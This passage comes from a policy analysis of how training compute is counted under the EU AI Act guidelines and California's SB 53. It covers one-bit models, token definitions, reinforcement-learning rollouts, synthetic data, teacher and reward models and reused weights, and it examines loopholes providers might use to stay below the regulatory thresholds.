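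The chips do no multiplications for unused experts and store no results for them, so Casper and colleagues' stricter rule also gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2's pre-training.

### One-bit models and 0.16ND

The Commission's rule that all operations count equally is simple to apply to 8-bit training but harder to apply to one-bit models. In BitNet, the best-known design, each parameter can have only one of two values, such as +1 or −1. Multiplying by −1 only changes a number's sign, so special hardware could replace multiplications with additions and subtractions.

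Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. They compare the energy needed for one multiplication and one addition in models with 30 billion parameters. An ordinary 16-bit model needs 7.66 picojoules for the pair and BitNet needs 0.20, about 38 times less. Dividing 6 by 38.3 gives 0.16.

But this calculation measures energy, and most of the saving comes from using less energy per operation. In the same figures, the energy for addition falls from 2.45 to 0.14 picojoules, although the model still has to do the additions. Additions make up half of 6ND, so a chip that performed no multiplications would still perform about 3ND operations, almost 19 times the suggested figure.

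A realistic count for training is higher still. One-bit parameters can remove one operation per parameter per token from the forward pass and another from the step that passes the error back. Calculating how to adjust the parameters involves multiplying intermediate results by errors, neither of which has to be a one-bit number, so the total falls only from 6ND to 4ND. On ordinary chips, which multiply by +1 and −1 like any other number, it stays at 6ND.

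For a one-bit model with 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the estimates are:

| Formula | What it assumes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | The chips perform every multiplication | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 4ND | One-bit parameters need no multiplication | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 3ND | Training needs no multiplication at all | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| 0.16ND | Energy savings count as fewer operations | 4.8 × 10^23 |

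With 0.16ND, a developer could perform 3.75 × 10^26 operations by the ordinary count before its reported total reached 10^25. Using this formula conflicts with the Commission's rule, and with Erben and colleagues' own advice to count the operations performed and treat every precision equally. They also describe 0.16ND as a formula for inference, the use of a finished model, although the factor of 6 they start from is for training. A provider in the EU could cite their study for 0.16ND, but would have no good argument that the result is accurate within 30%.

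Integer arithmetic leaves a more serious gap in the EU rules. A one-bit model can run its forward pass with integers, but the AI Act's threshold refers to floating-point operations. A provider that left out an integer forward pass would remove a third of 6ND, lowering the total in the example above from 1.8 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission wants providers to count "all operations" equally, but adds only that floating-point precision makes no difference. Under a literal reading of the Act, a model trained entirely with integers would have zero training compute, which legislators can hardly have intended. California's law avoids the problem by naming integer operations.

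## What counts as a training token

The result of the 6ND formula depends as much on the number of training tokens, D, as on the number of parameters, N. Developers can count tokens in at least four ways, and the counts can differ several-fold for the same training run. The European Commission's examples mostly settle how to count tokens in pre-training. The rules are less clear about reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then trains on some of them.

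### Four ways to count

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with three passes over 1 billion tokens of questions and answers. Questions make up 60% of the tokens, but the training software measures the model's error only on the answers. The software also adds padding to shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, which increases the number of tokens by 50%.

| Meaning of D | Tokens |
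|---|---|
| Unique tokens in the dataset | 1.0 billion |
| Answer tokens over three passes | 1.2 billion |
| All tokens over three passes | 3.0 billion |
| All tokens over three passes, with padding | 4.5 billion |

The European Commission defines D as the total number of training tokens "used for training", which could describe several of these counts. Erben and colleagues define it more precisely as the number of training tokens processed.

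### Repeated passes

Developers who have little data often train on the same text many times. Each pass through the dataset, called an epoch, takes as many operations as the first, because the parameters have changed and the chips have to calculate everything again.

The Commission's Model G is an extreme case. It has 2.6 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion tokens in total:

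all passes: 6 × (2.6 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP
unique tokens: 6 × (2.6 × 10^9) × (61 × 10^9) ≈ 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP

The Commission gives the first result as 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the lower EU threshold. Counting only unique tokens would divide that estimate by 164, putting it at less than 1% of the threshold. The Commission's calculation rules this out because it counts tokens in every epoch. Epoch AI likewise multiplies the number of training examples by the number of epochs.

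Repetition is harder to notice when a developer repeats only its best data. Suppose a dataset has 12 trillion tokens, and the developer uses 1.5 trillion of them four times and the rest once. The model then processes 16.5 trillion tokens. If the model has 110 billion parameters, its estimated training compute is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP based on the dataset's size and 1.1 × 10^25 based on the tokens processed. An outsider who knows only the dataset's size would wrongly place the model below the EU's higher threshold.

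### Prompts and padding

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of prompts and good answers. Developers usually apply loss masking, which leaves the prompts out of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), because they want the model to learn to answer prompts rather than write them.

Masking saves very little compute. The chips still run the prompt through the model, because the answer depends on it. In the backward pass, the error on the answer travels back through attention to the prompt's tokens, so the chips also calculate how the parameters that processed the prompt should change. They can skip only the output layer and part of the last transformer layer. A prompt token therefore takes almost six operations per parameter, and D should include it. In the example above, counting only the answers would lower the estimate by 60%, far outside the Commission's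 30% margin.

Leaving out the prompt tokens in fine-tuning data has little effect on the total for a large model trained from scratch. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of its pre-training compute. They assumed 1,000 tokens per example, including both prompt and answer. If half of those were prompt tokens, leaving them out would lower the model's total by about 0.5%.

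Padding raises the opposite problem, because the chips process it even though it contains no data. An architecture-based estimate that takes D from the dataset leaves padding out, and it is unclear whether a provider is allowed to do this.

Good software avoids most of this waste by packing short texts together. Uneven lengths also cause waste when a model generates text, because chips can sit idle or process padding until the longest answer in the batch is done. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They estimate that starting a new answer as soon as one finished prevented 54% waste.

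### Images, sound and video

A published token count for a model that handles images or sound may cover only text, everything that enters the language model, or both that and the encoders' inputs. Encoders often receive many more pieces than they pass to the language model.

Suppose an image encoder with 600 million parameters divides each picture into 1,024 patches and merges them into 256 tokens for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each picture comes with a caption of 50 tokens, and the developer trains both the encoder and the language model.

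| What the count includes | FLOP per picture and caption |
|---|---|
| Caption tokens only | 2.4 × 10^12 |
| All tokens entering the language model | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| Those tokens and the encoder's patches | 1.8 × 10^13 |

Counting only text would make the estimate almost eight times too low. The full count is only 25% higher than a count that leaves out just the encoder, and that difference is within the Commission's margin.

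The encoder can account for a larger share of training compute when the input is audio. Suppose an audio encoder of the same size processes 50 short frames per second and passes 12.5 tokens per second to a language model with 2 billion parameters. The encoder then takes more compute than the language model, and the full count is 2.2 times the count for the language model alone. If the developer freezes the encoder, so that it needs only forward passes, the full count is still 40% higher than the count for the language model alone.

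Each video contributes many images. At two frames per second, a one-minute clip has 120 frames, or 122,880 patches with the image encoder above. If the software merges neighbouring frames after encoding, the language model receives fewer tokens, but the encoder has still processed every patch.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep token counts and sequence lengths for text, and similar statistics for other kinds of data. With those records, a regulator could check whether D leaves out the encoder's inputs.

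### What a rollout costs

Reinforcement learning repeats three steps:

1. The model generates several answers to a problem, token by token.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Each answer is a rollout. It can be a short text or a long series of actions, such as searching documents and running code.

Generating a rollout token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes the usual six. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore uses 8N operations per rollout token, where N is the number of parameters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same figure, or 10N if a frozen copy of the model also processes the rollout. Developers use such a copy to limit how far the model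 drifts from its starting point. One rollout token thus takes as much compute as 1.33 or 1.67 ordinary training tokens.

Developers often train on only some of the tokens they generate. Many methods train a model by comparing its answers to the same problem. If all the answers get the same score, the model can't learn from them, and the developer may discard them. The table gives compute per generated token, in operations per parameter.

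| Share of tokens trained on | Generation | Training | Total | Total ÷ training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| Half | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| A quarter | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.33 |
| A tenth | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.33 |

If a developer trains on a quarter of the tokens, counting only the training compute gives 1.5 units instead of 3.5. This count leaves out a larger share of the total when the developer trains on a smaller fraction of the tokens.

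Generating the training data can take almost all of the compute if a system searches for good answers. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, explored many possible continuations before each move. According to Erben and colleagues, this took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move took 10^11 FLOP. An estimate that counted only the training would have left out more than 99% of the compute.

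For agents that work over many turns, providers also have to choose whether to count a token each time the model receives it. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes Thomson Reuters' language models for legal and other professional work. In one part of the training, the model does legal research, and the software resends the whole conversation to it at every turn. If ten turns add 4,000 tokens each, the final conversation has 40,000 tokens, but the model receives 220,000 in total. Software can store earlier results and process only the new tokens. If it doesn't, a provider might argue that the repeated work is recomputation to save memory, which the Commission lets it leave out. That exclusion covers activations, and it is unclear whether it extends to this case.

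### Whether the guidelines count rollouts

The Commission's annex doesn't mention rollouts, but its rule on synthetic data seems to cover them for the 10^25 threshold. The rule includes data the provider discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for generating all 100. A developer that trains on a quarter of its rollout tokens is in much the same position, so the right figure is 3.5 units.

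The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer that published its rollouts might claim this exemption for the compute it used to generate them. The Commission's reason hardly applies here, since a developer can identify its own rollouts, but the exemption's wording doesn't exclude the claim.

The exemption for "purely diagnostic" work is less promising. Before reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 team had a model attempt problems and removed those it solved too often. The results of such a step determine what the model trains on, so it isn't purely diagnostic, even if a provider calls it an evaluation.

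Whether generating rollouts counts is less clear for the 10^23 threshold, which uses the narrow definition and covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A provider could argue that generation only supplies data and that the update starts with the training pass. But reinforcement learning can't update the model without first generating rollouts.

Erben and colleagues would include computation that uses the model's current state to create training inputs, such as self-play. But their criteria exclude outputs that never feed into an update. On that reading, the developer that trains on a quarter of its tokens would count the generation of only that quarter, for a total of 2 units. They acknowledge they have limited insight into reinforcement learning for reasoning and would need more technical details to give definitive guidance.

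The Commission's general formula doesn't help, because the accompanying text describes a different calculation. The text multiplies the number of full passes, forward and backward, by the operations in a full pass. The formula uses the number of forward passes instead of full passes. The two agree in ordinary training, where every forward pass has a backward pass, but generation has only forward passes. The text therefore gives 1.5 units, while the formula gives 7.5 because it counts each generated token as if the model had trained on it. Neither matches the 3.5 units the chips performed.

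California's SB 53 doesn't mention rollouts either, but it counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. Generating rollouts is a step in reinforcement learning, so a developer would have trouble justifying leaving them out.

### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

How much these definitions matter depends on how much compute developers use for reinforcement learning. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Reinforcement learning's share has grown since then, but few developers publish it, and the available figures measure different things.

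| Model | Reported or estimated share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the base model's pre-training compute |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning took about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | The stages after the base model took 8% of chip-hours in the final runs |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | Reinforcement learning took 44% of Thomson Reuters's own training compute |

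The first two estimates come from Epoch AI. If reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pre-training, it made up about 17% of the two combined.

The Olmo 3 figures show why chip-hours are a poor guide to training compute. The final post-training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 96,561 chip-hours, compared with 1.12 million for the base model. Generating rollouts used 87% of the post-training energy, and the chips that trained on them were idle about three quarters of the time. Morrison and colleagues also put reinforcement learning higher, at 17% of all chip-hours, but that figure includes experiments and failed runs.

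Reinforcement learning's share of operations was much smaller. The training chips processed about 18.7 billion rollout tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP at eight operations per parameter per token. If the base model's training reached 30% utilisation on H100s, it took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning then accounts for 0.4% of the total, or 0.7% if the developer trained on a quarter of the tokens it generated.

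The gap arises because generation uses chips inefficiently. To produce each new token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and it spends most of its time waiting for them. In a 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Even 5% may be too high for Olmo 3, because at that utilisation its post-training chip-hours would give 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, two to four times the count from tokens. A developer with a similar run could therefore lower the reinforcement learning part of its estimate considerably by counting tokens instead of assuming a utilisation, and the lower figure might well be more accurate.

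Thomson Reuters built Thomson-1.0-Large from an existing open-weight model and left that model's pre-training out of its table. Chen and colleagues used the Commission's hardware-based method and got a total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning accounted for about 2.0 × 10^23 of that, counting the chips that ran the judging model. Its share would be lower if the total included the base model's pre-training.

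Their utilisation figures are unusually high, at 85% for continued pre-training and 35% and 56% for the two stages of reinforcement learning, so the total may also be too high. The share is less sensitive to utilisation. It would be 57% if utilisation were the same in every stage, and 40% with the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges.

A few companies may have gone further. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, the software company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute for reinforcement learning on its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into pre-training the base model. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe AI companies as intensely focused on scaling up reinforcement learning. This is consistent with Cursor's claim, but they don't give reinforcement learning's share of training compute.

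Epoch AI's article estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, a rate at which it could soon exceed pre-training compute. That growth has to slow once reinforcement learning uses a large share of a company's chips. In 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* still described the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin.

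Small experiments suggest that the best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared ways of dividing a given compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Larger models gained little from more reinforcement learning on one measure of performance, so the result may not carry over to commercial models.

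The next table shows how far leaving out the generation of rollouts would lower a model's total compute.

| Reinforcement learning's share of the total | All generated tokens trained on | A quarter trained on | A tenth trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 17% | 4% | 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 13% | 29% | 38% |

If a developer trains on a quarter of its rollout tokens, it can leave out the compute used to generate them and stay within the Commission's 30% margin, as long as reinforcement learning makes up less than about 40% of total compute.

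Suppose a developer uses 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 2.0 × 10^24 to generate rollouts and 1.5 × 10^24 to train on a quarter of them. The total is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, or 9.5 × 10^24 without generation. The lower figure is within the margin, but the Commission's rule on synthetic data puts the model above the threshold. For a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, the two totals are 1.15 × 10^23 and 9.5 × 10^22. The narrow definition applies here, and the guidelines don't make clear which figure is right.

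## Synthetic data, teacher models and reward models

Developers also train models on the output of other models. A large model may write texts for a smaller one to learn from, or grade the smaller one's answers. Under the EU's guidelines, providers must count some of the compute for running the other model, but need not count the compute for training it. A provider may be able to leave out the compute for running it too, by publishing the data or describing the process differently. For a small model that learns from a large one, leaving this out can lower the reported total by a factor of two or three.

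### Three costs

A student model learns from a teacher model. Developers use compute to train the teacher, run it to generate the outputs the student learns from, and train the student.

The teacher can generate text that the developer adds to the student's training data. It can also process the student's training text and calculate, at each position, the probability of every possible next token. The student then learns to match these probabilities, which contain more information than the one token that came next. Epoch AI calls the first method synthetic data generation and uses "distillation" only for the second.

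Running the teacher takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token instead of the six for training. If the teacher has N_T parameters, the student has N_S, and the teacher scores every token the student trains on, the ratio of the two costs is:

running the teacher / training the student = 2N_T / 6N_S = N_T / (3N_S)

Running a teacher more than three times the size of the student therefore takes more compute than training the student.

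The European Commission counts the student model's training and the generation of private synthetic data toward the 10^25 threshold. Providers need not count the training of a teacher model or a reward model (a model that grades answers during reinforcement learning). The narrow definition used for the 10^23 threshold probably excludes generating text before training.

### A large teacher and a small student

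Suppose a developer has a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 6 trillion tokens of text, and the developer keeps the best 3 trillion. The developer then trains a student model with 60 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including those 3 trillion.

training the teacher: 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP
writing the text: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP
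training the student: 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP

If the developer keeps the text private, the student's compute under the Commission's rule is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Only about half of that comes from the student's own training.

If the teacher instead scores all 15 trillion tokens, running it takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the student's training gives 1.74 × 10^25.

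### Discarded samples and failed experiments

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic samples even if the developer later filters them out, but developers may leave out failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results they discard.

The two rules can apply to very similar work. Suppose the developer in the example generated 3 trillion tokens with one set of prompts, found them poor, changed the prompts and generated 3 trillion more, which it kept. It could call the first batch a failed experiment and report 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it had instead generated all 6 trillion tokens at once and filtered them afterwards, it would have to report 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

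The Commission doesn't say how much a developer has to discard, or at what point, for filtering to count as a failed experiment. A small trial that leads to better prompts clearly fits the exemption. Half of a production run fits less plausibly, but a developer that works in batches could call the discarded half a failed experiment and point to an unused batch in its logs.

A company's accounts may already mix these costs together. In 2026, after the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai went public, Denain and Wu wrote for Epoch AI that companies use much of their compute before the final training run, on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. To apply the guidelines, a provider needs records that separate the private synthetic data from the experiments.

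### Publishing the data

As with rollouts, a developer could publish its own synthetic data and claim the exemption for publicly accessible data. If the developer in the example publishes the 3 trillion tokens it kept, it can argue that the student's total is 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The discarded samples also seem to be excluded from that total, because the Commission counts them only when a model trains on synthetic data that isn't public.

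The developer would need to publish only about 4% of the text it kept. It has to remove 2 × 10^23 FLOP to get down to the threshold, and publishing 130 billion tokens would bring the total to 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP. It could choose the text that is least useful to competitors.

The Commission doesn't specify when the data must become accessible, or whether it must be available without registration or payment. A developer could therefore wait until training is over and publish the data only if its compute total is too high. It would have to notify the Commission earlier if it already knew that the model would cross the threshold, so this works best if its original estimate assumed that it would publish the data.

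Publishing probability scores is less practical. Storing 50 four-byte scores for each of the 15 trillion tokens would take 3 petabytes.

### Distillation or data generation

Developers don't agree on what distillation means. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the word for any process in which one model learns to reproduce another's abilities by training on its outputs. Both versions of the example are distillation under that definition, but only the version with probability scores is under Epoch AI's.

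The Commission exempts "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", where "parent" means teacher. The Commission doesn't mention the compute used to run the teacher. If the teacher generates text, the rule on synthetic data clearly covers that compute, even if the process is called distillation.

The guidelines are less clear about whether to count the compute used to produce a teacher's probability scores, but counting it fits them better. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the teacher's scores plainly contribute. This brings the student's total to 1.74 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider could argue for a total of 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP on the grounds that the scores aren't synthetic data, because the student still trains on text that people wrote, and that the Commission deals with distillation only by exempting it.

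The wide definition of distillation has a more legitimate use. If writing text for a student counts as distillation, the exemption clearly covers a model that only writes training text. Otherwise, someone could argue that the compute used to train that model belongs in the student's total under the general rule, because the model is not a parent in Epoch AI's sense and isn't much like the reward models and value functions that the Commission gives as examples of exempt auxiliary models.

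A developer can also train teacher and student at the same time. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, and that one of them, Maverick, was technically "codistilled". In codistillation, a single forward pass through the teacher can both contribute to the teacher's training and produce scores for the student. The provider can assign that pass to the teacher, whose training is exempt. In the example, the student's total would again be 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the provider could truthfully say that producing the scores took almost no extra compute.

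The exemption also applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this would exempt the training compute of a model that serves as its own teacher. The Commission can't have meant that, because it also says that any compute directly contributing to parameter updates should be included. It probably meant an earlier version of a model that teaches a later one. If the later version starts from the earlier one's weights, the earlier version's training compute still counts under the rule on reused weights.

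### Data from someone else's model

Many developers generate data with a model they don't own, often through a paid online service. They know how many tokens they received but may not know how large the model is.

The best-known case is Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme example. Epoch estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training budget, and that the data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. At that ratio, a model with between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP of training compute crosses the EU threshold only if its provider counts data generation. Omitting it would lower the total by 20%, which is within the 30% margin, but the Commission's rule requires providers to include it.

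As worded, the rule also applies when another company's model wrote the data. Suppose the developer of the 60-billion-parameter student bought the 3 trillion tokens from a supplier. If the developer assumes that the supplier's model had 100 billion parameters instead of 400 billion, the estimate for generating the data falls from 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total falls to 6.6 × 10^24. If it also assumes that the supplier discarded nothing, the total falls to 6.0 × 10^24. A developer that can't find out the true values could make either assumption honestly.

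Epoch AI notes that developers use models to judge and filter existing text for training data. An 8-billion-parameter model that processed 30 trillion tokens to select the student's training data would use 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9% of the student's training compute. The general rule seems to cover this compute, but the rule on synthetic data doesn't, because the model generates no data.

Kimi K2's developers used models to create practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and grading rules. The student model may read the tasks but never see the grading rules. It is unclear how much of this work counts as synthetic data, and Epoch AI says current counting rules don't neatly cover it.

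### Reward models

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Building a reward model can involve generating and comparing millions of answers.

The exemption for training a reward model probably also covers generating answers that only the reward model trains on, because the Commission's rule on synthetic data applies to data that the final model trains on. If the developer later trains the final model on those answers, the compute used to generate them counts.

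The exemption doesn't mention running the reward model, which can take more compute than the rest of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters writes answers and trains on a quarter of the tokens, while a reward model with 70 billion parameters reads them all. For each token written, the operations are:

writing: 2 × 30 billion = 60 billion
training: 6 × 30 billion × 1/4 = 45 billion
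grading: 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion

The total is 105 billion operations per token without grading and 245 billion with it. The general rule supports the higher figure, because the grades determine what the model learns. Thomson Reuters counted the chips that ran its judging model, although it could have argued for leaving them out.

A developer can also train one model both to answer and to grade, in which case two of the Commission's rules conflict. The Commission exempts the training of an auxiliary model, even if that is the same model that answers, but it also wants providers to count every operation that updates the model's parameters. Counting the operations is safer, since training a model to grade can also change how it answers.

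### From the draft to the final guidelines

The Commission's AI Office consulted the public in April 2025, three months before the final guidelines. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed counting activities that are part of training and those that feed directly into it, such as synthetic data generation. The final general rule is broader, but the Commission added a list of exemptions.

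| Compute | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Counts, with no exemption | Need not count |
| Data from another company's model | Counts, but reasonable estimates are enough | Counts if the data isn't public, with no special rule |
| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | Need not count |
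| Training a reward model | Not mentioned | Need not count |

Casper, Bailey and Schreier say that the draft counted teacher models, but the draft's section on estimating compute doesn't mention teachers or distillation. The nearest rule counts the training of the original models when a developer makes a new model by combining smaller ones or reusing their parameters. A student that learns only from its teacher's outputs contains none of the teacher's parameters.

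The AI Office excluded work done before the large pre-training run, such as research and prototypes, and developers often finish training a teacher before they start on the student. Training a teacher arguably "feeds" into the student's training, but the AI Office was thinking of activities like generating data. The final guidelines therefore settled this question, which the draft had left open.

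The larger change was the exemption for public data. Under the draft, the developer with the 400-billion-parameter teacher would have had a total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP whether or not it published the text. The AI Office had already recognised that providers might not know how a dataset was made or how many samples its creator rejected, so it allowed reasonable estimates. Providers would have had some room to choose favourable assumptions, but they couldn't have excluded all the compute used to generate their own data by publishing it.

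### Which upstream compute should count

Casper and colleagues want developers to count upstream compute broadly, including the compute used to train teacher models. Their main concern, as with multiplications by zero, is that developers can manipulate the total by moving compute into a stage of development that the rules leave out.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a company could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and distil it into a student model below the threshold, selling only the student. The student may be as capable as a larger model that would have been above the threshold.

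The AI Act may still apply to the unreleased teacher. A recital that the AI Office quotes in its draft says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even though other models used purely internally can be exempt. But a regulator would first have to know that the teacher exists, and the student's compute figure wouldn't reveal it.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates training inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. They would exclude compute used to generate text that a developer could reuse to train other models, because generating such text is more like building a dataset than training a model. They acknowledge that this exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Act, which names synthetic data generation as compute to count.

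They apply the test to Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Several models wrote the answers and another graded them. A frozen copy of Tülu then calculated how likely it was to give each answer, and the main copy trained on the pairs. The answers and grades could be used to train other models, so the test excludes the compute used to produce them. The frozen copy's calculations are useful only for Tülu, so their compute counts. Together with the training itself, they took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 0.001% of the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model Tülu was built on.

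The test is less clear for distillation. Erben and colleagues would count running a frozen teacher to produce probability scores, but not training it. But if the teacher scores a fixed text, the scores don't depend on the student's current state, so the developer could calculate them in advance and reuse them for another student with the same vocabulary, just like synthetic text. The answer to the second question is clearly yes only when the teacher scores something the student has just written. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the problems that still need work.

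The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* has the narrowest scope, focusing on the model's own training. Erben and colleagues say it needs additions to cover cumulative compute. The guidance's rule on models never trained together also suggests that a teacher and a student should each have their own compute figure.

| Reading | Teacher writes text | Teacher scores every token |
|---|---|---|
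| Only the student's training, close to the Forum's view | 5.4 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues' test | 5.4 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Commission, teacher's output published | 5.4 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| Commission, half the text treated as a failed experiment | 7.8 × 10^24 | Not applicable |
| Commission, teacher's output private | 1.02 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Everything upstream, including the teacher's training | 5.8 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 |

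The Commission says only that providers need not count the teacher's training, so a provider could still include it, as in the last row, but would have little reason to. Without that row, the discretionary band is 1.9 if the teacher writes text and 3.2 if it scores every token.

### Reasons to leave out the teacher's training

Counting the teacher's training in every student's total would count the same operations many times. If the developer in the example made ten students, their totals would together include 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP for training a teacher that took 4.8 × 10^25. Even a student with 100 million parameters would be above 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would no longer separate large models from small ones. Many teachers have also learned from earlier models, and it isn't obvious how far back to count.

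Double counting can be acceptable because a threshold applies to one model at a time, and nobody has to add up the totals across models. The Commission already accepts it for reused weights, whose training compute counts toward every model built on them. A better objection to including a teacher's compute in its student's total is that this would put a very weak student in the same class as its teacher.

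Providers also often don't know where their data came from. Erben and colleagues note that it is hard to find synthetic text in a dataset and guess which model wrote it. Their example is UltraFeedback, a set of graded answers whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A provider that trained on it couldn't calculate the upstream total. This is a good reason to exempt data from unknown sources, but a company that trained its own teacher model has the records it needs.

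A compromise would be to count only part of the teacher's compute, based on how much the student learned from it. But Erben and colleagues say there is no reliable way to convert an improvement in capability into an amount of compute, even if an experiment shows that the teacher caused the improvement. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The teacher clearly mattered, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its compute to assign to the student. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among its students would be simple, but each student's total would fall whenever the developer made another one.

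These objections are much weaker against counting the compute used to run the teacher. If a developer generates text for one student model, it uses that compute once, for a known purpose, and can measure it. The Commission's distinction between training a teacher and running it is therefore reasonable. Its exemption for public data is harder to defend when the provider made the data.

### Rules that leave the total alone

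Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to handle unreleased teachers without adding their compute to the student's total. The first applies the duties to every student whose teacher is above the threshold. This avoids double counting, but on its own it would also cover the weakest students. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach, limited to distilled models above a certain cost.

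Their second proposal is to lower the threshold for distilled models by the same factor that distillation reduces training compute. They assume a reduction of up to ten times, which would put the EU's threshold for these models at 10^24 FLOP. The student in the example would then exceed the threshold on its own training compute alone, so publishing the data or relabelling the process would no longer keep it below.

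The factor of ten is poorly supported. It comes partly from comparisons of model size, such as a student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and a smaller model isn't necessarily as capable. In the cited comparison of models with equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. That would put the threshold at 4 × 10^24, and the student would still be above it. But a developer that used only a little distillation would face the same lower threshold as one that relied on it throughout, so both would have a reason to dispute what counts as distillation.

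## Base checkpoints, merged weights and discarded runs

A developer can also start a new model from the weights (stored parameter values) of an existing one. Under the EU's guidelines, the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total, even if another company trained them. But a company that modifies someone else's model may have no duties as a provider, even if the combined total is above 10^25 FLOP. Developers can also leave out training runs they abandoned, and it is not always clear which runs count as abandoned.

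### How weights carry compute

Developers reuse weights in several ways:

- They continue training a base checkpoint on more data.
- They initialise a new model, often a larger one, with an existing model's weights and train it from there.
- They average checkpoints saved at different points in one training run.
- They merge separately trained models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights.
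- They copy the feed-forward blocks of a dense model several times and train the copies as experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

Combining weights takes almost no compute. Averaging four checkpoints of a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, less than training the model on a single token. Nearly all the compute behind a merged model comes from the earlier training runs, so the reported total depends on which of those runs the developer counts.

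The European Commission wants providers to include the compute used to train any weights they merge, average or use for initialisation. It exempts public synthetic data but has no similar exemption for public weights. If a provider builds a new model on open weights that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its own, the new model's cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

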